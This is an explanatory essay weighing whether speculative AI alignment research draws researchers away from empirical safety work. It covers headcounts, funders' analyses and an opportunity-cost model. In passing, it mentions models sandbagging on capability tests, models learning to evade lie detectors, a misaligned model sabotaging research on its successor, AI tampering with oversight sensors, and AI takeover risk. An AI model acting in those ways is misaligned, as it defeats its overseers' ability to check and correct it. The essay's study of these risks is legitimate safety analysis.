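# Talent fungibility and the opportunity cost of speculative alignment research

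## Speculative and empirical alignment research, and who does each

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. The field is small, and its members disagree about what to work on. Most run experiments on existing AI models. A minority pursue speculative agendas, which are unlikely to succeed, would bring large benefits if they did, and get little feedback from today's models along the way. Some critics object that able researchers are scarce and that this minority could be doing urgent experimental work instead. Defenders answer that most of these researchers would not do that work, or would do it less well. Judging between the two views requires some knowledge of what the research involves from day to day and how many people do it.

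The alignment problem comes from the way developers build modern AI. They create a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, not by writing rules for its behavior. They adjust the parameters until the model's outputs score well on some measure, often the approval of human raters, which is only a proxy for what the developers want. A model can score well by producing answers that raters like to hear. It can also behave well throughout training and badly in circumstances that training never covered. Today people can catch many of these failures by reading what the model writes. They could not count on that with a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, because they would be unable to check its plans and code.

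### Experiments on existing models

Empirical safety work uses experiments to test, explain or improve the safety of existing machine-learning models. Lie detection is a typical example. Arb Research's third annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, covers two designs. A black-box detector uses only the model's text, while a white-box detector uses the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes an answer. To build a white-box detector, a researcher collects cases where the model tells the truth and cases where it says something it demonstrably knows to be false, records the activations in both, and fits a simple statistical classifier to tell them apart. It is harder to check whether the classifier still works on kinds of lies that were not in its training data. One use would be to catch a model that "sandbags", or deliberately does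 badly on a test of its dangerous abilities. Researchers disagree about what to detect. Arb Research notes that some require an intent to deceive, while others count any statement that the model believes to be false.

To train a model to be more honest, a researcher sets tasks on which a lie would earn a better score, uses a detector or a human grader to mark the lies, trains the model to avoid them, and then measures how often it lies on new tasks. This can backfire, since a model that loses reward whenever the detector flags it may learn to evade the detector and keep lying. Arb Research lists a paper by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave whose title mentions both outcomes, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

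Empirical alignment researchers spend their working weeks writing code, launching training runs, reading transcripts of what models did, and plotting results. The work requires programming skill, practical knowledge of machine learning, and often a lot of computing power. Researchers tend to find out quickly, sometimes within days, when an idea does not work.

### The main speculative agendas

Agent foundations is the mathematical and conceptual study of what agents, goals and optimisation are, meant to inform the design of safe AI. Its researchers hope to work out what alignment would mean for any goal-seeking system, whatever it is made of, to find out which designs are impossible, and eventually to describe systems that stay safe even when they examine and rewrite themselves. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes his work as reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking,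 and trying to state and prove theorems. He runs no experiments and finds it hard to imagine one that would help. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and he thinks current models do not show the phenomenon. He also thinks the field needs to understand what it already knows more than it needs new data. He models his approach on Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without experiments. Researchers in this field therefore train in mathematics, or sometimes philosophy, and need little engineering.

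A long reply under Altair's essay disputes this. The critic argues that humans and current AI models are both agents to some degree, so a theory that tells us nothing about either gives little reason to trust it about future machines. The critic adds that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that turned out to have a neat mathematical form. Another reader answered that information theory and much of Einstein's and Galileo's physics also began with thought, and that a few such successes could make up for many failures. Both sides accept that the work goes on without experimental checks, which is much of why it is speculative.

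Formal verification is an established branch of computer science. An engineer states in a logical language what a program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program does it on every possible input. Proponents of "guaranteed-safe AI" want to extend this to the behaviour of AI. An AI system would produce code or a control policy, along with a quantitative guarantee that it meets a formal safety specification, given a mathematical model of the world. In one version, a "gatekeeper" between the AI and its users allows only actions with a proof of safety. The British research agency ARIA funds work of this kind through its Safeguarded AI programme. Researchers write specifications, build proof tools, and test how well language models can generate code that comes with a proof. They need to know logic, programming-language theory or control theory. This work gets quick feedback. The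 specification and the world model are more speculative, since nobody knows how to define "harm" in terms a proof checker could use for an open-ended setting like a company or a city.

Brain-inspired approaches start from the human brain, which already has moral instincts. Steven Byrnes, who does most of this work, thinks human social and moral feelings come partly from particular innate brain circuits. He wants to identify those circuits, learn how they work, and adapt some of them for the reward system of a future AI. He expects that AI to use a form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) that nobody has yet invented. His plan therefore depends on neuroscience explaining the circuits and on AI developing in a way that makes the explanation useful. The work is mostly reading experimental research on brains and writing hypotheses to explain it, which requires knowledge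 of neuroscience and a good grasp of reinforcement learning.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, works on heuristic explanations. These are formal accounts of why a neural network behaves as it does, but they are less strict than proofs. ARC's researchers want to use them to estimate the probability of rare catastrophic failures from the network's structure, because random testing is likely to miss such failures. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophe. Arb Research describes ARC's current target as a method that is certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. Heuristic explanations could also help flag inputs on which the network produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. Day to day, the researchers state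 conjectures, try to prove or break them, and sometimes check them on small networks. The work suits people with a background in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

### Theoretical is not the same as speculative

"Theoretical" describes research that uses reasoning and proof instead of experiment, while "speculative" refers to the odds of success and the feedback available. *Our priority research areas*, the agenda for the Alignment Project grants from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is organized by method and discipline, running roughly from the most theoretical questions to the most empirical. That order doesn't show which projects are unlikely to succeed. Brain-inspired safety is highly speculative even though it rests on laboratory findings, and much of the work on guaranteed-safe AI is software engineering. Arb Research estimates that five to ten people, funded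 by AISI, try to prove that a given safety procedure would work with enough data and computing power. One such procedure is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. This work is theoretical, but it belongs to prosaic alignment, which aims to align AI built with current machine-learning methods.

ARC's work is theoretical, speculative and prosaic. *PSA* (2026), a short post by Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett, discusses how few people work directly on aligning superintelligence. In June 2026, one commenter on the post thought that theoretical alignment was in a slump because it no longer had an obvious place. Developers had built capable models by trial and error, without a general theory of intelligence, and alignment would presumably proceed the same way. Christiano replied that ARC's place was reasonably clear, since it plans to apply its methods to large language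 models. He described ARC's work as an ambitious foundational project with "a very different risk/reward profile" from incremental work. ARC's theorists and a lie-detection team therefore both study large language models, though with different tools, whereas Altair studies something that does not exist yet. This difference probably affects which researchers could switch places at least as much as whether they prove theorems.

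### How many people do each

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed count. It estimates that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents in September 2025, compared with about 300 in his 2022 estimate, with roughly another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The technical figure covers 67 active organisations, including university groups, non-profits, government institutes, company safety teams, and some programmes that mainly train or host researchers. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and he calls each final number an intuitive guess. He estimated 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Readers thought these figures were low, and one put DeepMind's safety team above 40. McAleese agreed that he could be underestimating, partly because his method misses staff who work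 on safety part of the time.

Arb Research instead estimated staff by agenda in December 2025, after about two hours' work on each entry. Its ranges are wide.

| Kind of work | Arb Research, December 2025 | McAleese, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | no figure | 8 |
| Formal verification ("guaranteed-safe AI") | 10–100 | 1 |
| Brain-inspired safety | 1–5 | 1 |
| ARC's theory work | 1–10 | 4 |
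| Iterative alignment in company training teams | over 500 | no separate figure |

The large gap for formal verification probably arises because McAleese counts one person at ARIA, although the agency funds many researchers elsewhere. The eight people he counts in agent foundations work in three small groups. He lists the ten-person team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long the best-known centre for this work, as having closed in 2024.

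McAleese's four speculative entries total 14 people, a little over 2 per cent of the technical field. Arb Research gives headcount ranges for three speculative agendas, and the upper ends total 115 people, most of them in formal verification. Its smaller theory agendas would add some tens more, though the same names appear under several headings. Even on generous assumptions, the argument over speculative research concerns about a hundred people, and possibly far fewer.

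Empirical researchers are harder to count. "Iterative alignment" in the table means adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs, which is routine work for the teams that prepare models for release. That category is nearly as large as McAleese's whole technical field, so the count depends heavily on whether such staff are considered safety researchers. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, published in March 2026, Parmy Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people. She based this on a rough estimate of how the companies staff themselves. Arb Research puts safety teams below 5 per cent of staff at each of five large AI companies.

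Nguyen and Barnett drew the circle much tighter. They wrote their post after meeting someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. Their list of those who do is short:

- ARC
- probably Sequent, a group announced the day before
- parts of Google DeepMind, for agent foundations and some of the work on debate
- scattered people at universities or working independently

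They classed much of the rest of the community as doing indirect work, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, policy, and control (ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned). They did not call this a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment. They later dropped the original title, which said almost nobody was working on alignment, because they thought it was unnecessarily provocative.

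Christiano thought the post was a significant overstatement. He counted "a few hundred people" working directly on alignment, including those who study how training generalises to new situations, how to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily check, and what goes on inside the networks. He granted that incremental improvements had drawn far more investment than methods that would keep working at any level of capability. Many researchers hope to align slightly superhuman systems first and then keep "building the plane as we fly it". Christiano still considered this alignment work, and said he might suggest that a newcomer build model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately misalign to study them. But he also saw a real chance that incremental methods would break down if AI started to improve itself very fast, and he thought that machine-learning researchers and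 policy makers predictably underrate foundational work.

Other readers tried to identify the source of the disagreement. One asked why ARC's ambitious attempt to explain neural networks should count when work that builds on current interpretability methods does not. Another guessed the reasoning was that what works on today's models may be weak evidence of what will work on superintelligence, and that people who try to align today's models will drift towards methods that work only because the models are weak. A third distinguished methods meant for AI of any capability from methods meant for the earliest superintelligent systems, which could be much easier to find and might be enough if those systems had time to help align their successors. If only methods of the first kind count, even Nguyen and Barnett's list is too long, since debate, as a reader pointed out, does not scale indefinitely.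 Many of Christiano's few hundred would belong on the list if methods of the second kind count too.

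## The charge that long-shot programmes take researchers from urgent work

The objection to speculative research is about opportunity cost, which is the value of the best thing that the same people would realistically have done instead. Someone who makes it need not think that agent foundations or brain-inspired safety is worthless, only that the people doing it would have achieved more elsewhere. Written out, the argument has four premises:

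1. Able researchers are the scarce input to AI safety, more than money, computing power or ideas.
2. One more researcher adds more in empirical safety work than in a speculative agenda.
3. The people in speculative programmes would otherwise do empirical safety work.
4. They would do it well.

The conclusion is that speculative programmes cost the field more than they produce.

The argument can fail if any one of these assumptions is badly wrong. If computing power limits what empirical teams can do, a theorist who joins one will mostly wait for machine time or take a place that another good applicant would have filled. If an extra person is worth about the same in either kind of work, it hardly matters who does which. If the theorist would otherwise have gone to a mathematics department or a hedge fund, closing the programme adds nobody to the empirical teams. And a good logician who is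 a poor experimenter may take up more of a supervisor's time than the results justify.

The charge can still hold if only some theorists would move to urgent work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of empirical work is worth ten times a year of speculative work. Closing the programme would gain twice what it loses if one theorist in five would switch and do the work competently, but only half what it loses if one in twenty would. A large gap in value can therefore make up for a moderate shortage of willing and suitable people, but not for a near-total one.

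This charge is separate from the claim that alignment research gives false comfort, though people sometimes confuse the two. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in 2023 that alignment looks just promising enough to encourage AI companies to press ahead, but delivers too little to make that safe. The commenter meant the whole field, but the argument also applies to long shots. It concerns how companies and governments react when they hear that clever people are working on the problem, so it could be true even if those people had nothing else to do. Moving them to experimental work wouldn't solve the problem and might make it worse, since visible progress is more reassuring than abstract mathematics.

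### Who makes the charge

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, came fairly close to making this charge in 2023. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 machine-learning researchers, and complained that many of the 300 were doing "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models". Deep learning had advanced through experiments and often crude tricks, and he expected alignment to advance the same way. He therefore doubted MIRI's work on decision theory and ARC's work on heuristic explanations.

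Aschenbrenner was nearly as critical of the experimenters as of the theorists. He compared mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, to doing particle physics to make a nuclear reactor safe just before someone switches it on. He thought the companies' main plan, to use AI systems to help supervise stronger ones, should be a fallback. Even so, he wrote that he was glad all of this work was happening. He proposed recruiting the best machine-learning researchers for a project on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for covid vaccines. He asserted that able people were scarce and that experiments informed by theory were the best use of them, but he did not discuss whether the existing theorists would switch to such experiments or be any good at them.

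Anthropic had already put the burden of proof on theorists in its first paper, in 2021. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, quotes the passage in *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of the field. Anthropic described part of existing alignment research as "rather speculative and theoretical" and argued that anyone who could address a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so". In its view, theorists had an excuse when there was no general-purpose AI to experiment on, but that excuse no longer applied once large language models existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and was once the leading advocate of agent foundations, later came to think there was too little time left for that work to have much effect. Both claims concern the value of the research, which is the second premise.

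In 2026, writers have mostly added urgency to the charge. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), finds that by several measures models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) compares the job with past engineering efforts in person-years. It offers a guess that the field has done 10 to 20 per cent of the work and is not on track to finish in time, and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate.

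That is a call for recruits, and recruiting new people could matter far more than reassigning existing researchers. McAleese's counts imply that the technical field was adding roughly 150 people a year by September 2025. If all 14 people he lists under speculative agendas moved into experiments, empirical work would gain as many people as the field adds in about a month. The generous figure of a hundred people would equal about eight months of growth. The charge could still matter if these researchers are much more capable than the average recruit, as its proponents may well believe, but that would depend largely on whether their ability carried over to experiments.

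### A funder's analysis

Daniel Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) is the fullest treatment of this charge by a funder. Dewey led the work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that was considering how much to support MIRI. In its work on "highly reliable agent design", MIRI was trying to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. In one strand, researchers looked for a theory of how to assign probabilities to facts that follow logically from an agent's beliefs but would take too long to deduce. In another, they studied how an agent could reason reliably about agents that it could not simulate because they had far more computing power.

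Dewey understood the case for this research to be that people may be unable to intervene once AI is advanced enough, that designers without a satisfying account of how AI should reason will make many mistakes, and that even minor mistakes could be catastrophic. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed case, but found none that persuaded them more.

Dewey reached his estimate in two steps. He first judged the research by itself, and gave it about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people to build aligned AI if it matured and there was little other alignment work. He knew of no complete axiomatic description of an AI system that had helped anyone prevent or fix a problem in one, and few AI researchers advocated the research. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and the foundation's technical advisers had also reviewed five of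 MIRI's papers, and their reviews suggested that the research had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other technical work. Dewey then lowered the figure to about 10 per cent to allow for other alignment work. He thought it more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and if that succeeded, MIRI's theory would add little.

A 10 per cent chance of significant help against a catastrophe is worth a lot, so the estimate did not settle the question of funding. Dewey weighed it against three other considerations:

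- *Field-building.* He expected most of the value of the foundation's grants in this area to come from increasing the number of people who knew both machine learning and the risks well. MIRI's research had won little support among AI researchers, so it was less useful for this.
- *Neglect.* Other funders and researchers were more likely to ignore MIRI's research than other alignment work, so the foundation's support would make more difference if the research turned out to matter.
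- *Readiness to absorb money.* MIRI could expand as soon as someone paid for it. Most technical safety work also took up a lot of the foundation's staff time.

He concluded that the foundation should support some of this work, at about MIRI's existing size. That would be enough to keep gathering evidence on whether the work applied to advanced AI, and to let other AI researchers find it and perhaps take it up. He was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow.

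Dewey came closest to the charge in his point about field-building, but the rest of his analysis fits the charge poorly. He was allocating money, which was what limited MIRI's growth, and he did not ask what MIRI's staff would do if they left. He preferred the machine-learning approach overall but still wanted some people on MIRI's, since a few researchers can add more in a neglected area than in a busier one. One commenter drew a much bolder conclusion from the same 10 per cent figure, writing that if a topic had that chance of being instrumental in averting an existential catastrophe, the right number of people to put on it would be "as many as are available".

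Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied that Dewey's summary of the case was decent, but he changed the emphasis. He did not expect most flaws in an AI system to be catastrophic, since a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working or misalign it in some obvious way. He worried more about choices that look small early in the design and make the system very hard to align later. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still caused security holes decades later. MIRI was mostly thinking of failures it could foresee, and chose basic problems whose solution would help with many of them at once. He thought it would be particularly difficult to hack together a way of directing a system's reasoning at the right problems late in development. Like Altair, he cited Turing as a precedent, along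 with Shannon and Bayes. Soares was defending the value of the research, and did not argue that MIRI's researchers would have been wasted on machine learning.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, questioned the comparison. Dewey relied heavily on Paul Christiano's ideas about learning from people, and Dai suspected that these looked better than MIRI's partly because fewer people had looked for flaws in them. He also noted that all four of the foundation's technical advisers on the MIRI grant, including Christiano, either had a background in machine learning or favoured it as a route to alignment, and he thought they might share a blind spot. Christiano answered that his approach was concrete enough to write as code, which made it easier to criticise, and that many of its problems would also arise in MIRI's.

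The 10 per cent should be lower now by Dewey's own reasoning, because much of it came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite unlike the machine learning of 2017, and today's leading systems are still neural networks. However, Ngo is excited about using agent foundations to align neural networks that other people have built without any such theory, a purpose Dewey hardly considered. It is also still unclear what a larger grant would have achieved. In the comments on the opening post of Ngo's series, readers disagreed about whether more money for MIRI in 2016 would have paid for a small team's attempt to build a self-improving friendly AI. One pointed out that Yudkowsky says he lost hope in 2015.

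### Is an extra researcher worth more in empirical work?

Assuming for now that the theorists would switch to experiments and do them well, the case for moving them rests on time and feedback. Research that takes fifteen years is no use if superhuman AI arrives in five. A theorist may also spend years on a bad idea that an experimenter would soon drop.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* answers the point about time by arguing that unfinished theory could be useful even if no human would have had time to finish it. If AI systems do much of the later research, people will have to tell them which questions to pursue and judge the results, and they can do this better for a subject they already partly understand. The argument applies particularly to agent foundations and decision theory, since interpretability and control more plausibly have short-term uses.

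In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods, and he would use a great deal of it to help automate more conceptual research safely. If he is right, AI will take over experiments first, and a human experimenter's contribution will shrink sooner than a conceptual theorist's. But his plan depends on making the first automated researchers trustworthy, which is largely empirical work to be done now. I would not expect his view to favour formal verification over experiments, since he would automate both early.

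Christiano makes the best-developed case for long shots in *Returning to ARC* (2026), where he explains why he came back to run the organisation. He gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will fail before AI is broadly superhuman. He argues that most current research tries to influence how training generalises, stop misbehaviour through monitoring and control, or detect misalignment, and that methods within each group tend to fail together. If very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers set it up, no adjustment to the training process will help, and detection would reveal the problem without solving it. Existing work would then give people time, probably months or years, to find another approach. He expects that period to be chaotic, so he would rather do some of the thinking beforehand.

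Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks its work over the next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6. If twenty researchers did that, each would account for 0.02 percentage points. To match that average, McAleese's 600 technical researchers would together have to cut the risk by 12 points, which they may do, but it is far from obvious. Christiano's figures are guesses, and he was recruiting for ARC in the same post. Still, they show how a project that will probably fail can compete with safer work. He also thinks that if ARC's bet is wrong, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months, which is quick for a speculative agenda.

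Yet Christiano concedes much of the critics' case. In a reply to a reader, he said that one of the main arguments against joining a project like ARC is that existing methods could probably be made to work, but a takeover might still happen because developers apply them badly. He thinks technical people should, by default, work on reducing that danger. He also wants the large majority of alignment work to go into scientific understanding, with "a bit of effort" for fundamentally new methods. So he would accept the second premise for most researchers but reject it for the first few who work on a promising long shot. Because so few people do speculative work, those first few are most of the people the charge concerns.

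Others doubt that an extra empirical researcher adds much. In late 2025 one alignment researcher argued that alignment was on track at the AI companies, Anthropic in particular, and that everyone else should work on something different, such as animal suffering or the welfare of digital minds. The researcher cited evidence including Cundy and Gleave's experiment, in which training against a lie detector cut a model's rate of lying from 25 to 5 per cent, and argued that each aligned model could help supervise a slightly more capable successor. If this is right, the charge matters less, but the case for speculative research is no stronger, because the field would need less empirical and speculative work alike.

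An Anthropic researcher agreed that current models were quite well aligned and that the present level of effort was working, but expected the problem to get substantially harder. The main worry was that a misaligned model used to design its successor would sabotage the research and pass on its own aims. Events since then support the more worried view. Christiano states that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent, and a commenter on his post pointed to models that had hacked several outside companies for weeks before anyone noticed. The same commenter was also pessimistic about empirical work, because incidents seemed to occur at similar rates across models whose developers had invested very different amounts in alignment.

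Ngo goes further and argues that some empirical alignment work had the opposite of its intended effect. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human ratings supply the reward. Alignment researchers at OpenAI developed it for language models, and raters preferred a model trained this way to one more than a hundred times larger that had only learned from written examples. OpenAI used the technique in ChatGPT, whose release brought many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano, who worked on the method, disputes how much it mattered to ChatGPT, and Ngo is not confident that faster progress was bad for the world. Ngo's objection is strongest against research that makes models more useful as well as better behaved. It is much weaker against tests for sandbagging, and he praises some of Anthropic's early interpretability work.

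He also distrusts arguments about what one more person would add, because the future could go so many ways that almost anyone can find one in which their preferred project matters most. He likens such arguments to an investor's promise to ride a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts. His warning applies fairly to claims that empirical work is obviously worth more at the margin, and equally to Christiano's figure of 0.4 percentage points.

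### The charge in reverse

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, thinks the opposite, that easier work takes researchers from more important problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most of the field to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He assumes this is true and tries to explain how it happened.

Wentworth's explanation is partly selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check. After a few months she realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Everyone can see that Bob has results, but nobody can easily measure whether they matter to human survival.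 If this happens across a field, most of the people who remain will be working on tractable problems, whether or not those are the right ones. Wentworth admits that his model does not rule out that they are the right ones.

He also thinks that individuals turn away from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and she can't see how to begin without trustworthy feedback. She goes back to something easier and justifies the choice afterwards, perhaps by saying that her work will help with near-term AI, which will then solve the hard part.

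This is an opportunity cost only if Bob and Carol would otherwise work on the hard problems, and do it well. Those are the third and fourth premises in reverse, and Wentworth's own account undermines them. He thinks that making any progress on the hard problems takes roughly the skill and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, and that most people who enter the field through effective altruism student clubs fall well short of that. He has found no substitute for years of technical study. If so, Bob's work on debate takes almost nothing away from the hard problems, because Bob could not have solved them. Wentworth recommends recruiting physicists and people of similar ability, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing one. Alice's case does not fit the original charge well either, because when she gave up on a speculative problem, she went into governance, not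 experiments.

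## How to work out the opportunity cost of one researcher

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls for scrutiny of the opportunity costs of particular technical approaches to alignment. For one member of a speculative programme, the empirical safety work that the field loses is roughly the product of three terms:

empirical work lost = *a* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

Here *a* is the chance that she would otherwise do empirical safety work, *p* is her productivity in that work relative to a typical researcher, and *d* is the share of her output that a replacement would supply. The result is in researcher-equivalents, so a loss of 1 means the field loses the work of one typical empirical researcher.

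The table gives two examples, with invented numbers, for a programme of 20 people. In one, most members are committed theorists who would otherwise compete for posts that others could fill. In the other, most could have chosen either theoretical or empirical work, and empirical teams struggle to hire.

| Illustration | *a* | *p* | *d* | Loss per person | Loss for 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
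| Committed theorists | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 |
| People who could do either | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.576 | about 11.5 |

None of these inputs is absurd, but the results differ by a factor of more than eleven because the terms are multiplied together. Moderate disagreements about each term will therefore produce a large disagreement about the opportunity cost.

The loss per person is also the break-even point for that person's speculative work. The programme is worth having if each member's research is worth more than 5 per cent of a typical empirical researcher's in the first illustration, and more than 58 per cent in the second. The earlier example favoured closure if one theorist in five would switch, but it assumed that the switchers would be as good as anyone else and would take nobody's place. If *p* and *d* are both 0.5, one theorist in five switching is no longer enough to justify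 closure.

The right value of *a* depends on how much speculative work one imagines removing. If a single programme closed, some of its members would join another speculative group. If all such work lost its funding, more of the members would have to choose between experiments and leaving the field.

Retraining lowers *p*, especially when time is short. Someone who needs a year to learn the work, and is then as good as anyone, has a *p* of 0.9 over ten years but only 0.5 over two. So a critic who stresses urgency strengthens the second premise of the charge but weakens the fourth.

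Averaging *p* over the whole programme is also a mistake, because only the people who would move matter. Suppose four of the 20 would certainly switch and the rest certainly wouldn't. If those four are the best experimenters in the group, with a *p* of 1, the loss in the first illustration doubles to 2. The people who would switch are quite likely to be the better experimenters, because people tend to move towards work they are good at.

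### Who would take her place

The term *d* measures job replaceability. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, popularised the idea with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the job, so her career choice saves fewer than 100 lives. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the organisation apologised for oversimplifying this, since some readers had concluded that they would add almost nothing in a good job. It gave three reasons for caution: an employer may leave a post empty if its first choice declines, the first choice may be much better than the runner-up, and a runner-up who isn't hired can do something useful elsewhere.

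If a theorist never applied to an empirical team, someone else now has the job she would have had. Had she taken it, that person might have joined another safety team, and the field would have had both of them. In that case *d* is close to zero, even if the two are equally good. If that person would have left the field, *d* depends on how their abilities compare.

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) explores that comparison with a spreadsheet that simulates random applicants. If ability follows a normal curve, as height roughly does, the best two applicants in a large pool differ by about 0.3 standard deviations, so losing the best is a modest setback. If ability follows a log-normal curve, where a few people are many times better than most, the gap can widen as more people apply, making the top candidate harder to replace.

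Applicants further down the list are much easier to replace. On the log-normal curve, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. For 100 applicants on a standard log-normal curve, *d* is roughly 0.7 for the best applicant and 0.95 for the tenth-best. Losing even the best applicant therefore loses only about 30 per cent of her output, so *d* would usually be as low as 0.2 only if the post stayed empty or the runner-up would have found other safety work anyway. 80,000 Hours did not know which curve fits real jobs. It suspected that ability varies widely in academic research, but citation counts probably exaggerate the differences, and employers' mistakes in judging applicants shrink all the gaps.

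The replacement could also be an AI system. Some AI companies plan to delegate much of their alignment research to AI, and *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* argues that people should therefore discount the value of human alignment research. An AI that can run the experiments she would have run raises *d*. If Carlsmith is right that experiments are easier to automate safely than conceptual work, *d* will rise first for empirical roles.

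People also call a researcher "replaceable" to mean that the research would go ahead whether or not she or her funders supported it. 80,000 Hours uses the earlier meaning in its surgeon example and this one in its example of a journalist who writes about neglected social issues. The newspaper could easily have filled the journalist's post, but the new person would probably have written about something else. In alignment, fifty people might apply for one post in agent foundations, so whoever gets it is easy to replace, but nobody would do the research if the post did not exist. By contrast, a company will keep training its models to follow instructions whoever leaves, because its products depend on it, but it may struggle to replace one specialist on the team.

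Only job replaceability belongs in *d*. Neglect affects how much the research is worth to a funder. Companies have commercial reasons to pay for some empirical safety work, but less reason to pay for theory that every competitor could use, so an outside funder may add less to the total amount of empirical work than it seems to. Lowering the value of empirical work for this reason and also raising *d* because "the companies would do it anyway" counts the same effect twice.

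### What else she might have done

Empirical safety work is only one of the things the researcher might do instead. Since nobody knows which she would choose, a full estimate is the sum of the value of each realistic alternative multiplied by its probability. Some theorists would become academic mathematicians, which has value of its own but may contribute nothing to AI safety. Others might take jobs making AI more capable, which many people in the field think is harmful.

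In the first illustration, 20 per cent would do empirical safety work. Suppose that another 50 per cent would go into mathematics, which counts as zero, and 30 per cent would work on capabilities. Suppose also that each person working on capabilities sets safety back by a quarter of a researcher-equivalent, after allowing for whoever would otherwise have had the job. The programme then deprives the field of 1 researcher-equivalent of empirical work but prevents harm equal to 1.5, so safety is slightly better off even if the programme never discovers anything. Someone who thinks faster progress in AI is good would instead add the 1.5 to the opportunity cost. If some empirical alignment work speeds up AI, as Ngo worries, the work the field loses is also worth less.

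80,000 Hours argues that the harm still matters even if the company would hire somebody else, because replacement reduces it by some unknown amount, and half of a large harm is still large. It adds that on most non-consequentialist moral theories it is wrong to harm someone even if another person would otherwise do it. This second argument may be a good reason for a researcher to turn down the job, but it doesn't change how much harm a funder prevents by employing her.

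### The last recruit and the average member

A programme's average member and its most recent recruit can have very different opportunity costs. Suppose 16 of the programme's 20 members are committed theorists, each with a 5 per cent chance of otherwise doing empirical work, a *p* of 0.4 and a *d* of 0.5. Each has an opportunity cost to the field of 0.01 researcher-equivalents. The other four joined when the programme last expanded and nearly chose an empirical team instead. Using the higher numbers from the second illustration, each of them has an opportunity cost of 0.576. The total is about 2.5, or 0.12 per person, so the last recruit's opportunity cost is almost five times the average.

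A critic could therefore be right that the programme should stop growing but wrong that it should close. Dewey made this kind of judgement in supporting MIRI at its existing size. Later recruits could instead have the lower opportunity cost, if the programme began with versatile people and then hired specialists. In either case, a decision about one more grant should use the opportunity cost of the last recruit, and a decision about closure should use the total.

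Adding up 20 separate estimates would slightly overstate the total, because each estimate assumes that the other 19 researchers stay where they are. If all 20 looked for empirical jobs at the same time, they would compete with each other, and the later hires would mostly displace people who were nearly as good.

The number of people already working on the other option also matters. The first few people on an approach often add more than the next few, so a community can gain by putting someone on a method it considers less promising if few people work on it.

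### Kitcher's model of divided research

The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), worked out when this happens. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays or guess at its structure by building models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give each individual a better chance, so they all rationally use X-rays. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked. Kitcher also cites the geologists who kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical arguments seemed to rule it out. He thinks geology was better off for having a few of them, even if their choice was unreasonable for an individual.

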